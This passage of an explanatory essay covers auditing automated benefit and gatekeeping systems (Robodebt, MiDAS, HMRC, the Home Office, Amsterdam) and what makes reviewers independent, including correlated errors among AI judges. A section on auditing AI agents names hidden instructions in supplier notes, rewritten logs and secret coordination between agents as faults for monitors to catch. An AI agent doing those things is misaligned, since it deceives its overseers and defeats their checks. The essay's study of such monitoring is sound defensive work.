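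By then the scheme had wrongly recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people. The government settled with victims in 2020 for 1.2 billion dollars, according to The New Daily (2023).

Lawyers identified the fault before launch, and the tribunal identified it repeatedly afterwards. The main failure was that the people running the scheme could keep both findings out of public view. An auditor with the same information and the power to publish it would have been harder to ignore.

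### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had already made a similar mistake. Its $47 million computer system, MiDAS, flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. In many of these cases, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging spreads his wages to $500 a week, so he appears to have worked while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

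MiDAS also often accused people without having all the information it needed. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press, and described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, point to a major fault in importing data. The system ran for almost two years without active human oversight, so nobody was there to notice the missing information.

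Reviewers later examined the fraud findings in two rounds:

| Review | Findings examined | Findings overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the US Department of Labor, late 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| By the agency, up to May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

The figures for the first round come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 93% that people often quote as the error rate of MiDAS covers only the findings that reviewers examined first. If the two rounds did not overlap, reviewers had overturned 27,837 of 36,881 findings by May 2017, or 75%.

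The agency planned to examine about 28,000 findings in the second round. If it overturned the rest at the same rate, wrong accusations would total about 34,000. The University of Michigan (2024) puts the total at about 40,000, which may include cases outside these reviews.

Some findings were also overturned without proof that the claimant was innocent. Averaged wages were behind 72% of the reversals in the second round. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often didn't do. This was the right way to treat an accusation of fraud without proper evidence, but the agency could not establish what some claimants had earned.

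The agency had earlier warnings. Its backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, four months before the automated findings stopped, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). In February 2016, the state auditor reported that judges had affirmed fraud in only 8% of appeals. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) is wrong to infer a 92% error rate for the whole system. But judges upheld so few findings that the agency should have reviewed the cases nobody had appealed.

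In April 2016, the state auditor found that the agency had not properly notified accused claimants in 2014, which kept them from appealing in time.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began its full review only after outsiders pressed for it. When the first results came out in December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that Congressman Sander Levin wanted the state to re-examine every automated finding from the period. According to the agency, it finished the review in August 2017 and announced refunds of more than $20.8 million. Affected residents waited nearly nine years for a separate $20 million settlement.

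### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays child benefit, which people generally lose if they move abroad. In 2024, it piloted a rule that checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants against Home Office records of air travel. If the records suggested that a claimant had been away for at least 12 weeks, HMRC could suspend the payments and ask for proof of residence. The pilot went well, and HMRC then used the rule widely.

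According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC knew the travel records could be wrong about where someone lived, for example because they can include people who booked a flight and then cancelled. During the pilot, experienced staff therefore first checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and tax. If it showed the claimant was still working in the UK, the payments continued.

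HMRC dropped this upfront PAYE check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the check was too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them. It moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. Staff made the decision at a workshop in May 2025, and HMRC's internal auditors later found that nobody had formally assessed the risks. That November, the government gave Parliament a different reason, saying HMRC had left out the check "to streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025).

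A cross-government board carried out an outside review, but only of whether the Home Office could lawfully and safely share its data with HMRC. The board recommended wider use after seeing the pilot results, although HMRC had already decided to change the process that produced them. HMRC did not tell the board about the dropped check before final approval in July, because it regarded the check as an internal matter outside the board's remit. The board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major changes.

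Another change was accidental. The pilot used absences from the previous 12 months, but the expanded scheme used the previous five years. The share of claimants with a matching travel record stayed about the same, so HMRC didn't notice until after the rollout had begun. The longer period made the scheme more likely to flag a family for a stay abroad that ended before the child was born.

By October, HMRC had suspended child benefit payments to 23,794 claimants. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* describes a woman whose payments were suspended after a five-day trip to New York with her son. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family had not travelled because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. People who flew from Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic of Ireland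 also appeared never to have returned.

HMRC tracked how much fraud it found and how much money it saved, but it had no direct measure of how eligible claimants were faring. In mid-October, it realised something was wrong when claimants' calls increased and journalists and MPs began raising cases. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month and brought back a simpler PAYE check. HMRC acted much faster than the agencies in Australia or Michigan. It also commissioned an internal audit, which identified the weak oversight by December.

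The National Audit Office compared the pilot with the expanded scheme, using figures from April 2026:

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by a PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

If HMRC had kept even the simpler check at the start, 5,327 claimants would not have lost their payments. But the dropped check does not explain all of the difference between the pilot and the rollout. With the PAYE cases removed, 39% of the remaining claims turned out to be eligible in the pilot and 48% in the rollout. HMRC says this is because it had begun letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard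 of proof. Some of the difference may therefore come from how HMRC judged the claims rather than from the claims themselves.

The pilot's count of ineligible claimants may include some eligible people, because HMRC ended payments to those who did not respond to its letters. Although the pilot was successful, it also suspended payments to 1,411 eligible claimants. HMRC judged this acceptable, having predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for such people. In the rollout, many such claimants received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

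HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave the latest figures when he wrote to the Treasury Committee on 2 September. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and 9,300, or 39% of closed cases, as ineligible. About 100 cases remained open. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants (90%) were eligible.

At the end of November 2025, only 8% of closed cases were ineligible, but HMRC had closed just half of all cases, and eligible claims were quicker to settle. By the end of February 2026, the share was 41%. In November, almost everyone the scheme flagged would have seemed eligible, whereas someone looking only at the pilot would have expected most to be ineligible.

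HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the PAYE check restored, and it now asks for evidence before suspending payments. Of about 650 new cases closed by late July, almost half were ineligible. That rate is better than in the first rollout, but it may change as slower cases finish.

HMRC maintains that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff decided on each suspension. But the data matching largely determined which cases they considered. Officials who had a list of matches but no employment records had little chance of spotting a family that had never left.

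### When the law changed but the software did not

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss required tasks such as appointments and job searches. The heaviest penalty cancels their income support, after which they must reapply and wait four weeks. Until April 2022, officials had to impose a penalty at this stage unless the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials discretion over cancellation, so they had to consider the person's circumstances before deciding.

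The two agencies responsible never changed their computer system to match the new law. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the system went on cancelling payments automatically, without anyone considering those circumstances. In effect, the agencies had kept an evidence rule that the law no longer allowed. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, they unlawfully cancelled payments 985 times, affecting 964 people.

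Both agencies had quality assurance processes, but neither caught the problem. The system followed its old instructions, so a reviewer could find the fault only by comparing those instructions with the new statute. The Ombudsman also found that the department that drafted the change had not consulted enough with its own operational staff or with Services Australia, which made the payments.

The department eventually discovered the fault itself, which counts in favour of internal review. But the Ombudsman found a significant delay before the department paused cancellations. Another 45 people then lost their payments automatically under a related provision. The department formally told the Ombudsman in December 2024, two days before the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents charities, raised its own concerns. ACOSS (2025) describes the investigation as a response to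 its complaint and says it had warned ministers about harm from the framework since 2018.

In a second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Ombudsman examined how the department had tried to put things right. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each. The Ombudsman judged this approach unfair because people who wanted to claim more had to find old records of losses the department had caused.

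The second report also showed that First Nations people made up 46% of those who had lost payments, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. These percentages don't show where the difference arose. Private employment companies recorded many of the missed tasks that led to penalties, and the Ombudsman found that officials overturned their decisions at a high rate. The evidence may therefore have been unreliable before it reached the system, which then ignored people's circumstances.

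The department also commissioned an outside review of the framework from Deloitte, a large consulting firm. Deloitte's report contained AI-generated errors, including references to works that do not exist. Being outside the department did not prevent Deloitte from accepting sources without establishing that they were real, though this does not prove that its conclusions about the framework were wrong.

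### A rule that outsiders could not see

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses an automated tool to help find sham marriages, which people enter to avoid immigration law. The tool sorts couples into "pass" and "fail", and couples who fail face an investigation, according to Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*. The tool is an admission rule for investigations, so being admitted is bad for the couple.

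The current version of the tool dates from April 2019. The Home Office used machine learning to develop it from three years of earlier marriage referrals, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) warns that the tool would probably reproduce any bias in those referrals. If officials had been quicker to suspect couples of a certain nationality, the tool could learn that bias.

Public Law Project, a legal charity, discovered the tool through freedom of information requests and published its concerns in February 2021. Outsiders have since learned that the tool uses eight risk factors, including the couple's age difference and shared travel history. According to openDemocracy, the charity found that a marriage involving an Albanian was almost twice as likely to be investigated as one involving a Bangladeshi, the next most investigated nationality.

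The charity asked for the full criteria, and the Home Office refused because publication could help people avoid detection. The Information Commissioner sided with the Home Office. A tribunal did the same in 2023, though it accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination" and "potential bias". According to Casemine's summary, the tribunal decided that protecting immigration controls mattered more than disclosure, and noted that the tool did not make the final decisions alone. The Upper Tribunal dismissed a further appeal on 28 February 2024 (*Public Law Project v Information Commissioner*, 2024), leaving the charity still unable to see the whole rule after three years of effort.

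Couples of one nationality might fail more often because more of their marriages are shams, or because the tool is biased against them. According to EIN's *Marriages involving Greeks, Bulgarians, Romanians and Albanians are disproportionately investigated, PLP says*, the charity argues that the only public evidence for the first explanation is the tool's own results. Those results can't show which explanation is right if the Home Office rarely investigates couples who pass. It could investigate a random sample of them, but that would put people nobody suspects through an unpleasant process.

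Nobody outside the government has shown how accurate the tool is, so it would be unfair to count this as a proven failure. The Home Office also has a reasonable argument against publishing its criteria, since a couple who knew them could prepare for them. But an auditor could still read the criteria in confidence, test the tool and publish the findings without the criteria.

### Amsterdam's decision to stop

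Amsterdam tested its own system and accepted a bad result. From 2021, the city worked on Smart Check, a model meant to identify social assistance applications that needed further investigation. According to the city's public register of algorithms, the model used 15 data points and learned from historical data, and an employee would check its output. The city also analysed the model for bias by age, country of birth, nationality and other characteristics.

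An early version gave biased results in testing, so the city revised it. When the city tried the revised model on real applications, some biases remained, including one against women. The city abandoned the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's account of a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

The case is a good reason not to dismiss internal review. The city's staff had spent years on the model and had reason to want it to succeed, but they did not assume that correcting the bias found in the first test made the revised version adequate. They also announced beforehand that they would use the pilot to determine whether the new way of working was better for residents, which gave them a natural point to stop if it was not.

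Like Amsterdam, HMRC tested its system on real people before using it widely. HMRC then removed a check that had been part of the test, so its favourable result no longer described the process it was about to use. Amsterdam's pilot went badly, so we don't know whether the city would have kept the model unchanged after a good result.

Amsterdam's test also had a drawback, because people who applied during the pilot were subject to a model that turned out to be unfair. But outsiders could check the city's account of what went wrong, because the city answered a public records request by giving the journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants.

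## What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer's independence depends on more than whether she works for the organisation under review, although people often judge it by that alone. An outsider may still depend on the organisation for her fee, use the same AI model as the system she is checking, or work from records that the organisation has changed. Deloitte was an outsider when it reviewed Australia's penalties for job seekers, yet its report cited works that do not exist.

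*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades a reviewer from 0 to 3 on each of these points. The scheme is meant for audits of AI agents, including audits by other agents, but most of it applies equally well to gatekeeping rules.

| Grade | Who appoints and pays the reviewer? | What does the reviewer share with the system? | Who could have altered the evidence? |
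|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody, because the system or its operators review themselves | The same AI model and version, tools and hosting | The system, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | The same organisation, which uses a second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the provider, who control the logs |
| 2 | The audited organisation, which hires a separate one | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before it lodges the record with an outside witness |
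| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, which also guarantees access | No AI component, and the reviewer has her own route to the data | Only someone who can break into the secure hardware that produced the record |

Ghanem and Al-Bander set an audit's overall grade at the lowest of its three grades, reasoning that anyone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. An auditor appointed by a regulator with full legal powers would still get a 0 for the audit if she ran the audited system's own model on that system's own account of events. They also cap the second column at 1 if a supplier won't disclose which components it uses.

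Suppose the benefits agency hires an outside firm to reread a sample of closed claims. The firm scores 2 for payment. Its staff read the files themselves, so they share no AI model with the matching software. But the files come from a database that agency staff can edit, so the firm scores 1 for evidence, and the audit as a whole can't score higher than 1.

### Who appoints and pays the reviewer

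A randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, provides unusually good evidence on auditor payment. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons a year and reports to the state regulator. The rules already had safeguards: audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

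Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently reporting some measurements they had not taken.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to select about half of 473 plants at random and require them to use auditors whom the researchers assigned by lottery. A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings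 got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

Among the plants that still chose their own auditors, 29% of readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of these were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. In the reformed group, where plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, such false readings were 80% less common. Some audit firms worked for both groups at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully for plants in the reformed group than for the others.

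Average pollution also fell in the reformed group, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. There are reasons to think they work best together. If the researchers had only assigned auditors by lottery, a plant could still have bribed the one it got. If they had only added back-checks, a reputation for leniency would still have helped an auditor find clients. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right, but that evidence doesn't come from the random assignment.

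A gatekeeping rule is harder to audit than chimney emissions because competent reviewers can disagree about whether a claim is valid, while they usually agree on a pollution reading. The benefits agency could still use most of the pollution audit design. The legislature could appoint the auditor and pay her a fixed fee, and a second auditor could reread a random fifth of her files.

### Why two reviewers miss the same fault

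An honest and well-paid reviewer can still miss whatever the system missed. Let *p_A* be the probability that the system misses a fault and *p_B* the probability that the reviewer misses it. The probability that both miss it is

*p_A p_B* + ρ√(*p_A*(1 − *p_A*) *p_B*(1 − *p_B*)).

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both parties miss exactly the same faults.

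Suppose the software and the reviewer would each wrongly close 10% of valid claims. Out of 1,000 valid claims, the software would close 100. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the software's, both would err on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the 1,000 claims, so she would overlook 10 of the software's 100 errors. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.44, both would err on 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%, and she would overlook about 50. The agency couldn't distinguish these two kinds of reviewer by testing each one's accuracy alone, because both have the same overall error rate.

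Software engineers also needed independent checks in the 1980s. To make important programs more reliable, some projects had separate teams write versions from one specification, then compared the results. Swedish State Railways ran two signal-control programs and turned the lights red if their outputs differed. This works well unless both programs make the same mistake at the same time.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested how often separately written programs fail on the same input. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted.

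The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more versions failed. If their errors had been unrelated, we would expect about 127 such tests from their individual failure rates. On two tests, eight versions failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. The program had to determine whether three points were in a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. All the common faults that the researchers found in their preliminary analysis involved students from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them.

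These students shared no code, yet their errors were related, so having people work separately isn't enough to make errors unrelated. Knight and Leveson caution that they studied one small problem. They conclude only that multi-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they are useless. The question is current again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

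### Why nine AI judges can count as two

An organisation might try to solve this problem by adding reviewers, for instance by asking several AI models to judge each case and taking a vote. Voting helps because unrelated errors tend to cancel out. Shared errors don't cancel out, however many judges vote. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is worth about as much as

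*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The formula comes from survey sampling, and it gives the number of independent judges whose average error would vary by the same amount. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99. A hundred such judges would be worth 2.2, and no number of them could be worth more than 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3.

The figure of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven companies on choosing the better of two answers. In a second test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation in this second test was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

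On that task, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. A panel of independent judges with the same individual abilities would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were therefore much weaker evidence than they looked, and 9% of them were wrong.

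Errors were only slightly more similar between two models from the same company than between two from different companies. The two models with the most similar errors came from Anthropic and Google.

Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks. This estimate may be too high, because Kohli drew ten human answers per item from a pool instead of following the same ten people throughout. Many of the sentences were also ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" were just minority opinions. But ambiguity can't explain the result on the task of choosing between two answers, where the correct choice was fixed in advance.

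Switching to a more accurate AI reviewer may not make the review more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An agency that made the switch might therefore get a reviewer that agreed more often with the system's remaining mistakes.

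Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors affect hiring. In the simulation, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the same applicants to interview for the same job. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, so shared errors account for only part of the gap. Still, an applicant whom one employer's model wrongly rejects can't count on the next employer's model to correct the mistake.

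In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, alongside language models that reason before they answer. Despite the difference in design, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's on the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong. Unrelated errors would produce 50.3% agreement. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters may have followed conventions that were missing from the written instructions. The judges would then have differed from the raters because they all followed the same text.

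The formula for panels is also limited to votes, whereas an auditor often needs only one reviewer to notice a fault. Taiko Toeda, who replicated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, pointed out that the same correlation can then have very different consequences. Suppose again that each reviewer misses 10% of faults and that ρ is 0.44. If some faults are invisible to every reviewer of the same kind, nine such reviewers together will miss about 4.6% of all faults, and adding more will hardly help. If faults just vary in difficulty, nine reviewers might miss only 0.9%. Tests on pairs of reviewers can't show which is true, so someone would have to test at least three together.

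People who reread claims by hand don't rely on the AI model in the agency's software, but they can miss the same things if they read the same filtered files. If an evidence rule has removed a widow's marriage certificate from her file, even a careful reader may reject her claim for the same reason the software did. To be independent of that rule, the reader needs the documents as the claimant sent them.

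### Who could have altered the evidence

An auditor who samples closed claims relies on the agency's list of them. If someone deletes 1,000 claims from the list before she sees it, she can examine every file in her sample correctly and still get the wrong total.

Tamper-evident records would let an auditor detect such changes. Each evening, the agency could calculate a digital fingerprint of that day's closed claims and send it to an outside body for safekeeping. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character in the records. The auditor would later recalculate the code from the agency's records. If the two codes differed, she would know that someone had changed the records since that evening.

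This would score a 2 in Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme because the agency could still invent or omit a record before the fingerprint is made. A 3 requires records from secure hardware that can prove which program produced them, though that proof wouldn't show whether the program's rule was good.

A record can also be genuine but incomplete. One company that applied the scheme to its own records had monitored 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because its program might have read only part of the page, and in 74 of those cases the program had stopped exactly at its size limit. A fingerprint of part of a page is valid for that part but does not cover the rest.

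Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state which population it covers, what it leaves out and why. This is especially useful for admission rules, because even an unaltered list of closed claims omits any form that the software never recorded as a claim.

### What the scheme implies for one audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander also apply their model to an imaginary AI agent that compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts. In one version, the company's internal audit team checks this agent with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs.

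They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults, and that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first. The second agent then catches only 9.9% of the faults that got past the first. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, so the audit reveals 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed.

That figure applies to two of the four kinds of fault they consider. The audit finds no faults of the other two kinds, because under the model's assumptions those can be found only in records that the operator can't rewrite. The table compares this audit with three alternatives.

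| Audit | Grades for payment, sharing and evidence | Hidden instruction in a supplier's note | Duplicate invoice with altered payee | Log rewritten afterwards | Secret coordination between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
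| Internal team, different technology, records from secure hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated all these percentages from inputs they chose themselves. The results are not measurements, and they warn repeatedly against quoting them as detection rates for a real system. When they varied the two main assumptions behind the 5.9%, it ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out anything the human auditors would find through their own work.

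On these assumptions, an internal team with different technology does far better than an outside firm that uses the audited system's own model family. The result depends partly on the generous assumption that an outside firm will report 90% of the faults it catches, even though the audited organisation pays it. The Gujarat auditors were also paid by the plants they audited, and 29% of all their readings falsely showed compliance. Even if every plant had been over the limit, they would have reported at most 71% of violations truthfully. The comparison is rough, because some of those auditors may never have taken a reading and so had caught nothing to report. But it suggests that payment may matter more than the model assumes.

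The calculation also shows a weakness in using the lowest grade as a summary. The internal team with different technology gets a 1 overall, but its worst result (51.6%) is better than the 45.8% of an audit that scores 2 on everything. A 1 for payment and a 1 for evidence are not necessarily equally damaging. Averaging the grades would be worse, since in this model it usually makes an audit look better than it is. It is more sensible to publish all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend.

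### What independence costs

Outsiders usually know less about the cases than officials do. Suppose an outside auditor reads the 400 closed claims from the benefits agency's lottery and recognises all 60 valid ones. But she doesn't know, as an official would, that a form used in some claims expired last year, so she wrongly counts 17 invalid claims as valid. She then estimates that the rule closed 77 × 50 = 3,850 valid claims, when the correct estimate is 3,000.

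Ghanem and Al-Bander's model has no penalty for false findings like these, so it always favours more auditing. They acknowledge this and ask auditors to publish how often they raise false alarms as well as how often they find real faults. The auditor could also show the agency the disputed files before reporting and listen to its objections, as long as she makes the final decision.

Independence also costs money. Auditors in the Gujarat trial received nearly twice the market price, from a fund the researchers had raised for the study. A permanent scheme would need a levy or a public budget.

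Advice raises a less obvious problem. An organisation wants to know what will pass, and a helpful auditor may want to tell it. In *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, first drafted in 2025, Matsuno models what happens when the auditor does. A company's manager wants to report the highest possible value for an asset. The auditor knows the right value, which could be anything from 1 to 9, and is willing to accept any figure within 1 of it.

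If she tells the manager that the right value is 5, he reports 6, the most she will accept. If she says nothing, his best gamble is to report 8, and she has to reject it three times out of four. She does better to be vague and say only that the value is between 5 and 7. He again reports 6, because she would be too likely to reject a higher figure. The true value may be anywhere in that range, so his report is usually off by less than 1, the amount he would overstate it by after a precise answer.

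Matsuno also finds that a more independent auditor, who tolerates a smaller error, can give less guidance overall when the manager has a strong incentive to inflate the figure. The model assumes that the auditor never lies and that the manager knows nothing she doesn't. The second assumption doesn't fit the benefits agency, whose managers know much about their claims that an outsider wouldn't.

The dilemma is easier to manage for a gatekeeping rule if the auditor publishes the standard but withholds the details of the test. She can safely publish a 2% limit on wrongful rejections, because an agency that aims for the limit will turn away fewer valid claims. But if she announces that she will sample only claims just below the matching threshold, the agency can correct only those. The auditors in Gujarat knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a back-check, but not which readings the engineers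 would repeat.

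## How an outside auditor tests a gatekeeping rule

An independent auditor has to find out whether the benefits agency's rules are adequate. She normally begins by obtaining the rules in force, setting a standard, and tracing each rule to its legal or empirical basis. She then samples rejected cases, restores evidence that the software left out, and submits test cases of her own. She reports the results and tests again when something changes.

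The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services used several of these steps to audit private insurers in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Medicare Advantage insurers provide public health cover for a fixed payment per patient, so they may profit by refusing care. They can require doctors to get approval before a treatment. The inspectors drew random samples of 250 refused requests for approval and 250 refused payments from the decisions of 15 large insurers in the first week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, and that 18% of the refused payments met both those rules and the insurers' own billing rules.

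### Obtaining the rules in force

The agency's manual may not match what its software does, so the auditor should ask for the code, the current thresholds, any settings that a supplier controls, and the agency's instructions to staff. She also needs the date each took effect. When HMRC accidentally extended its search of travel records from 12 months to five years, a reviewer who had only documents from the pilot scheme would have tested the wrong rule.

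The auditor can check her copy of the rules by applying it to, say, 1,000 recent claims. If it closes the same claims the agency closed, she probably has the rules in force. If it doesn't, either her copy is incomplete or the software isn't following the rules she received.

The agency may object that disclosure will help people game its rules. If the software never checked claims for less than $500, for example, a dishonest person who knew this could claim $499. This is a good reason not to publish some rules, but the auditor can still read them in confidence, as with the Home Office's marriage tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers audits of leading AI companies, recommends secure environments where auditors can run tests but can't take protected information away.

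Secrecy also harms honest people. The widow in the earlier example could have enclosed her marriage certificate if she had known about the surname rule. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because people can learn about a hidden rule from its results. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that someone who can only query an AI model can still reverse engineer some of its characteristics. An adviser who submitted many benefit claims might find the matching threshold in the same way.

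### Fixing the standard in advance

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as an evaluation of evidence against a specified claim, scope and set of criteria. For the benefits agency, these could be:

- **Claim:** the admission rule closes no more than 2% of valid claims.
- **Scope:** every claim in the batch that the agency closed without examining it, including incomplete forms.
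- **Criteria:** what proof makes a claim valid, how to count doubtful files, how many claims to sample, and which results count as a pass or a fail.

The auditor should publish these or leave them with someone else before she opens a file, so that she can't adjust them to suit the results.

### Tracing each rule to its basis

Every rule needs support from the law or from evidence. For the surname rule, the auditor would look for a statute that requires surnames to match. If there is none, the agency must believe that mismatched surnames are a sign of invalid claims, and she would ask for the data supporting that belief. If the agency has no data, she can report that as a finding before sampling any claims.

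Tracing a rule can reveal a gap in the law instead of a clear breach. The Medicare inspectors found that insurers had refused requests using clinical criteria that Medicare's coverage rules do not contain. For example, an insurer might require an x-ray before a more advanced scan. Doctors working for the inspectors judged the refused services medically necessary. But official guidance was not detailed enough to show whether insurers could use such criteria to refuse requests, so the inspectors asked for new guidance.

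Rules that a model has learned from past decisions have no author who can explain them, so the auditor must look for a basis herself. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, the kidney study mentioned earlier, looked for one in the allocation of deceased donors' kidneys in the United States. Patients normally receive offers in order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates while the offers are made. The researchers trained models to predict whether anyone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. When acceptance is unlikely, the models recommend offering the kidney out of sequence, which may save it but passes over patients with higher priority.

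Two of the models use readable rules. A rule could settle a case only if the rule's 99% confidence interval lay entirely on one side of a set threshold. On 21,574 test kidneys, 113 such rules settled 93.5% of cases and left the rest for individual review.

The AI agent that carried out the exploratory audit compared these rules with 18 research papers and two other documents. It recommended keeping 62 rules provisionally, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. One of the eight would offer kidneys out of sequence if they have good quality scores but come from donors with very high creatinine, a sign of kidney injury. The agent proposed keeping these kidneys in sequence because recent studies suggest that such an injury does not necessarily make a transplant less likely to last.

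That is a useful question for clinicians, but the recommendation has a gap because the model predicts whether anyone will accept a kidney, while the studies examine how well a kidney works after a transplant. If doctors and patients keep refusing these kidneys, keeping them in sequence could waste more of them. The researchers had also told the agent to prioritise rules driven by creatinine, so it is unsurprising that six of its eight proposed reversals concern possible kidney injury. The agent gave specific reasons for the eight reversals and a few other rules, and judged the rest by type.

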